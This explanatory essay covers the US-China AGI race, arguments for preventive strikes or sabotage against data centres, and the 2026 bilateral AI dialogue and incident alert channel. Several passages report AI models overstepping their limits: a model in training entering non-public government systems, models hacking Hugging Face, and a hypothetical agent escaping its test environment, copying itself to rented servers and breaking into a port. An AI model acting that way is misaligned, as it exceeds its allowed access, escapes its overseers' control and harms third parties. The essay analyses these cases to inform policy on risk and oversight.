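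*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Philanthropists help fund RAND's work on AGI, but RAND says they have no influence on its findings. In one paper, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between the two uses, such as separate hardware for military AI.

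AI Frontiers is more hopeful, and argues that intelligence agencies could spot a superintelligence project by its electricity use and the movements of top researchers. Those signs may reveal a dedicated government project. They are less likely to reveal a company that reaches superintelligence by improving its ordinary products in data centres it was building anyway, which is how American laboratories currently work.

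The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a different argument against the deterrence theory. If the first country to use AGI gains an almost permanent advantage, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can act. The threat of sabotage, which is meant to make a government wait, could then make it hurry or hide its work.

### *Superpowers and AGI*

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes questions whether the first country to build AGI would win. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether it will arrive, and asks how it would change the competition between the United States and China.

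Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would have to apply it to particular tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. If an AGI designed a better submarine, the navy would still need shipyards, welders and several years to build it. Stokes writes that converting AGI into power could prove unworkable in some cases.

He identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could affect the balance of power. The examples and complications below are illustrations, not his own.

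| Mechanism | Example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | AI designs products and manages factories | Power stations and machinery take years to build |
| Influence over information | People worldwide get their news from one country's AI | Other governments can block it or support a substitute |
| New military capabilities | AI plans operations and designs weapons | Armed forces must still make, test and supply them |
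| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | The leader's own system damages its power grid | The damage may spread to the rival |
| Downstream political effects | Mass unemployment divides a society | The country that adopts AGI first may suffer first |

The last two rows could leave the first country to build AGI weaker than before, a possibility that talk of "winning" leaves out.

James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another of the RAND papers, sees nuclear weapons as the main barrier to military dominance. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, and it could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep key systems off the internet. Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome these obstacles or provide a perfect missile defence. So even a country with a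 huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar point about hacking. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but did not disable Ukrainian society. Better AI hackers would still have no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks. This is reasonable, although the Stuxnet virus reached isolated equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, and an AGI might find more such openings than people have.

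Fearon's argument is also limited, because nuclear weapons that can prevent an invasion can't stop a rival from taking over export markets or offering other countries technology they can't get elsewhere. AGI could give a country great influence even if it didn't let that country conquer anyone.

Stokes divides the coming competition into four phases. In the first, both countries pursue AGI. In the second, one is close to building it, in the third only one has it, and in the fourth both do. A country that is behind has most reason to consider sabotage in the second phase, when it could still stop its rival from building AGI. But the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or in secret. R. David Edelman told Brookings that nobody would receive "some big memo" when AGI arrived, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. If he is right, a government that plans to attack just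 before its rival builds AGI might not recognize that moment, or might already have missed it.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Stokes considers four ways of interpreting Chinese behaviour to examine whether China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that China's approach is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

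Chan (2026) told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. On the Brookings podcast, he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Officials consider AI a powerful technology, like computers and the internet, and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry, so a shortage of chips may explain some of the apparent lack of interest in AGI. The Wire China argued in 2025 that the real AGI race was between American companies, which used fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

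The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, and calls AGI a top-priority project for the Chinese Communist Party. Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local programmes since 2020, and Beijing has a state-backed Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. According to Jamestown, the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 made targets linked to AGI part of China's modernisation programme. But the plan's best-known targets are for adoption of new AI devices and agents, which is meant to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models well short of AGI.

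Statements by Chinese founders are better evidence that China is also pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that superintelligence was the ultimate goal and AGI only a starting point. Founders have commercial reasons to talk this way, since a grand aim attracts researchers and investors, but two of China's leading AI companies still have the same stated goal as OpenAI.

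Both views can be correct, because one is mainly about the government and the other mainly about companies. *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the Chinese scholar Lu (2026), also treats the two countries as taking different paths to AGI, so China could be interested in AGI without racing for it the way the United States does.

Beijing's handling of chips also suggests that it is not racing to build AGI first. It has left some 600,000 Nvidia chips sitting in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed the first AGI would decide everything. Beijing may expect a long contest, in which case it does not share the American belief that a few months could be decisive.

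Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That could change quickly, and an American crash programme is one of the most likely triggers. Signs of such a shift would include the Chinese government forcing rival laboratories to pool their chips, or leading researchers disappearing from conferences and journals.

### When attacking looks cheaper than waiting

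A preventive attack is one that a country launches to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. A government is tempted when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the rival will win if left alone, *L* is the loss the government would suffer if it did, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking.

Suppose China is ahead, and American officials value the harm from Chinese dominance at $100 trillion. Bombing China's data centres has a 10% chance of starting a war that would cost $80 trillion, so the expected cost is $8 trillion. If officials believe China has a 5% chance of dominance, the expected loss from waiting is $5 trillion, and attacking makes no sense. If they believe the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $20 trillion, and an attack seems worthwhile even though nothing in China has changed.

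The break-even point in this example is 8%. Bombing might only halve China's chance, because engineers can rebuild data centres and the researchers would still have their knowledge. In that case, the break-even point rises to 16%. It is lower for attacks that seem less likely to start a war. If an attempt to corrupt the training software would stop the project and had an expected cost of $1 trillion, it would look attractive at any probability above 1%.

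Reducing a nuclear war to a number is crude, and no government could estimate these numbers with any confidence. But the example shows why exaggeration is dangerous here, even if it seems harmless elsewhere. Someone who overstates *p* or *L* to win funding for American AI also strengthens the case for an attack, and Chinese officials can apply the same formula to American data centres.

In another of the commissioned papers, Karl Mueller of RAND makes the general point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a hint of this from a RAND exercise. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. An exercise cannot show what a president would do, but bypassing those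 procedures would exclude some of the people most likely to question that belief.

Stokes's paper brought the subject into public debate in September 2026. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes considers how a "laggard state" might sabotage a leader's AGI and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discusses strikes on data centres, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

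The coverage was more hawkish than the paper. Wilkins reduced the idea to bombing Chinese data centres, and The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), left out the other options. Stokes formally recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China gets it first.

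An exercise can make an extreme option seem normal, although it is not a plan for war and officials might learn from it that strikes would fail. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight said that striking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, threatened that China would respond with missiles against American soil, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu is a commentator who holds no office, so his threat was not government policy. Data centres are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

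Mueller describes three ways a country can discourage a preventive attack. It can protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve less. It can threaten retaliation, which raises *C* but works badly against untraceable sabotage. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology, which lowers *p* or *L*.

Other RAND researchers would reduce *L* by making countries less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest preparing to withstand the arrival of AGI instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Repairing the software of water companies and hospitals would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

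A game-theory model from RAND suggests that the US and China will both have reason to speed up AI development until they can coordinate and each knows that the other understands the dangers. AI Frontiers is more optimistic, arguing that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected the other to. The accounts differ mainly in how much they assume each government expects to gain from building AGI first, so agreement would be easier if governments were less convinced that this would give them a decisive advantage.

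The papers also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in effect argues that speed is the problem, because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep its progress secret.

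### What the results of 2026 change

The first step of the claim is much easier to believe than it was when the commission made its proposal. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Rendall and colleagues think AI engineering's reliance on coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself. In the survey of American practitioners, the median forecast for AGI was 2032, but the survey closed before most of the mathematical results.

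There is less evidence for the second step. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains. The acceleration may be starting, but nobody has shown anything close to a tenfold increase.

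Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof in minutes, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, whereas a new missile needs flight tests and a new drug needs clinical trials. Edelman argues that power comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, and that a model with perfect scores is worth little if it stays in the laboratory. The PLA and the Pentagon both still struggle to connect AI to their existing data and equipment.

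Most estimates put the American lead at well under a year, which looks too short to produce lasting dominance at the current pace of research. Chinese laboratories can narrow the lead by distilling American models or reading published work. But if AI research ran ten times as fast, even a lead of eight months would matter a great deal.

That makes the speed of research more important to watch than the ranking of models. Stokes wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. Laboratories could add to this by reporting how long their researchers take to achieve a given improvement with and without AI. The figures would be awkward to share, however, because a report that American research had sped up tenfold might persuade Beijing that waiting was too dangerous.

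## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In an August 2026 paper on AGI, Jacob Stokes recommended diplomatic channels with China. The following month, Washington and Beijing agreed to create two: a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a line for alerting each other to accidents. They have published very little about how either would work.

### From Geneva to Washington

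Before 2026, the two governments had held only one official meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, although in November 2024 the two presidents agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons.

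In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment argued that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy with China, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). That is an awkward basis for a permanent channel, because a government that talks only when it is ahead might stop as its lead shrinks, when each side could have more reason to fear the other.

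On the weekend before President Xi's return visit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

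Trump's public statements that week were much less cooperative. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 24 September, the day after Xi arrived in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. Late the next day, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

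The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Analysts told CBS News that it had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

### The exchange due in November

The next session of the dialogue was due by November. In September, the newspaper Sing Tao reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape human control. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week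 later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not announced a date for the exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US limits on renting chips took effect. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not discuss its definition, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

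It is unclear whether officials also held the promised exchange. No date, participant list or agenda for a separate session appears to be public. The governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each government published

The two governments published separate accounts of the September summit. The Chinese terms come mainly from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and Lonergan quotes both governments' documents.

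| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Not in the list of outcomes |
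| Preventing misuse together | Not in the passage Lonergan quotes | Included |
| Human control of AI | Not in the passage Lonergan quotes, but Bessent expected to discuss it | Included |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected to discuss it | Not in the list of outcomes |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent said the presidents had agreed on it | No known statement |

The last row is the most important. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His statement appears to be the only public evidence of this agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an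 "action plan" for a stable relationship.

Bessent described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview, saying that no *major* military operation should begin without a person. A rule covering every military decision might forbid warship guns from firing automatically at incoming missiles. Many American and Chinese warships carry such guns because a crew may have only seconds to react. The narrower rule would allow automatic fire. It would also allow a general to order a blockade and let software choose which ships to attack. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

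Both versions still go further than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But both governments published that sentence, so either could quote it back to the other, whereas Beijing could say it never agreed to Bessent's version.

### How an alert could work

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent to find software flaws, and the agent escapes from its test environment. It copies its tools to rented servers in three countries and breaks into the scheduling system of a Chinese port. Real incidents have come close to this. EconoTimes reports that during training in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI's models also hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, according to Roytburg.

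If the channel were working, the two governments might respond in six steps:

1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report and what they may disclose.
3. They send Beijing the time of the escape, the addresses of the servers, the agent's likely behaviour and a statement that nobody ordered an attack.
4. A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and passes it to the port and the security ministries.
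5. Chinese engineers look for the addresses in their own records and block them, while the company shuts down any servers it can reach.
6. Both sides confirm that the agent has stopped, and the Americans later explain what went wrong.

Without an alert, the port's engineers would see only an intrusion from servers rented by an American company. If it happened during a crisis over Taiwan, they might reasonably suspect American spies.

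The engineers can check the addresses but not the statement that nobody ordered an attack. That statement is more believable if it arrives early. Suppose Chinese analysts initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect Washington to report a real accident 90% of the time. If the message arrives only after Beijing complains, Washington might send it 60% of the time even if it had ordered an attack, so the analysts should still see a 40% chance of an attack. If the message arrives before Beijing notices the intrusion, it would ruin a real operation, so Washington might send it only 5% of the time if it had ordered an attack. The chance of an attack then falls to about 5%.

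These percentages are invented, but they show why the first hours matter most. Those are also the hours when the company and the US government know least about what happened.

### What the governments have not settled

The most basic gap is the lack of a clear definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear from the start what would justify using the channel. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

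A low threshold could produce so many alerts that Chinese duty officers stop reading them carefully. If American laboratories had 300 harmless escapes and three dangerous ones a year, reporting them all would send Beijing about six messages a week. Reporting only confirmed damage would avoid this problem but miss the early hours, when an alert is most convincing.

It is also unclear which models count as a country's own. Bessent described alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That category is fairly clear for a closed model running in its developer's data centre. But if a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer may not know about the attack, in which case Beijing would have nothing to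 report.

China's concern for regime security could make the definition harder to agree on. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI's security risks as dangers to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international stability. The Chinese account of September includes a promise to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Beijing might apply those words to a network of AI accounts that criticises the party, but Washington would probably consider the criticism free speech. Chinese officials might also hesitate to report an accident that would embarrass the party.

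Neither government has said who would answer an alert. The Treasury has led the American side, but the government's main model testers work for the Commerce Department, and the cyber agencies would have to trace an intrusion. He Lifeng has the rank that China's foreign ministry lacks, but his main responsibility in the talks is trade. Attaching AI to the trade talks gives it regular attention from senior officials, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt the AI talks, and the future of the tariff truce is unsettled.

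The armed forces are discussing a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which they will conclude as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's September list. The loss of an aircraft over the Taiwan Strait would probably fall under that memorandum, even if faulty AI caused it. The two governments would need to either decide in advance which line to use or send consistent messages on both.

They must also decide what an alert may reveal. To help China block the agent, American officials might have to describe the software flaw it used, and Chinese intelligence could then exploit that flaw elsewhere. If Beijing replied with a list of infected systems, Washington would learn which Chinese networks were vulnerable. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Server addresses and times would fit that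 description and be enough for the first alert.

### Lessons from the Cold War

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Their purpose is to make each side's behaviour easier to understand. They would not limit what either country builds or change which one is stronger, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) had already considered such measures for military AI.

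Some Cold War precedents are encouraging. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that US aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. The alert about the port in the invented case would similarly explain an alarming event before the other side guesses at its purpose.

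An even closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But such a promise does not guarantee openness. In 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster for more than two days, until after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. An AI accident might leave no comparable trace for other countries to detect.

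AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies, rather than governments, run most of the advanced systems. An official responsible for the AI channel could learn of an escape only after the company did, and the company might delay reporting it for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. A hotline between governments will therefore be slow unless each government also gets prompt reports from its own country's AI companies.

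In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend a permanent dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which Chinese and American officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

That agreement has a mixed record, however. It did not prevent the collision near Hainan in 2001, and Beijing cancelled meetings under it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in 2024. This precedent suggests that talks can survive a bad relationship, but not that they will continue throughout a crisis.

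### What supporters want from the talks

Some former officials value talks mainly for what they reveal about the other government. For example, if Chinese officials cannot say who would shut down an escaped AI agent, the Americans have learned something useful even without an agreement. The unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue worked partly in this way.

Patricia Kim argues in the Brookings essays that rogue actors using AI threaten both countries, so the two have a reason to cooperate even as rivals. CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, considers misuse by non-state groups the most promising subject for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyber and biological risks. In the Tsinghua collection on the same subject, Xiao and colleagues report that many experts in both countries have similar concerns. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, writes that the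 talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

The shared-threat argument is stronger for biology than for hacking. A pandemic started by a terrorist in one country could spread to the other within days. Criminal hackers can choose their victims, so Beijing might worry less about those who attacked only Americans. Still, hackers in Changsha have used AI against victims inside China, so Beijing can't assume the problem is only American.

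The United States and China may not find every remedy for a shared danger equally attractive. Washington might ask Beijing to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, which are an important part of China's technological influence abroad. Those models also have defensive uses. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to defend itself from OpenAI's models, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The Carnegie Endowment proposes less divisive cooperation, such as improving physical security at biological laboratories worldwide.

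Others want the dialogue to limit AI itself. Chris McGuire, the former official who worked on the nuclear commitment, wants safety agreements that would probably put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to define red lines for uses such as cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Both aims are too ambitious for the next phase, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

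The day before Trump's post, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to develop systems for checking compliance and a global alert system. The later steps would require much more than the US and China have agreed to. Roytburg notes that a few well-funded companies, including Anthropic, would find it easiest to meet extensive testing and verification requirements.

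### Why sceptics expect little

Sceptics first cite calls that China did not answer. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The PLA ignored another request in late 2024. The two governments also agreed on a cybercrime hotline in 2015, but the regular talks tied to it lapsed after 2017.

A technical alert may be easier to answer than a call from a defence secretary, because answering it does not imply forgiveness or a political concession. But the receiving side still needs a duty officer with the authority to reply. If senior leaders had to approve every reply, an alert that arrived within seconds might go unanswered for a day.

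The lack of verification is harder to overcome. Either government could report only accidents the other was likely to discover anyway. Outsiders could then mistake a lack of reports for evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Partial reporting would still be useful in cases like the port intrusion, where the main danger is that the victim misunderstands something it can already see.

Critics also worry that talks could give away information or concessions. Sharing testing methods might reveal which abilities American laboratories fear most, and a full account of an escape could help someone repeat it. Beijing may also have other aims. Roytburg reported that Xi wanted looser chip controls from the September summit, and that talking about human control let China present itself as the responsible power. Washington can reduce these risks by keeping alerts brief and refusing to loosen chip controls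 in exchange for them.

The two governments could easily test whether the channel works by inventing an incident, sending an alert at an unannounced hour and timing the reply. They would not need to discuss a real model, and a missed test message would do far less harm than a missed warning.
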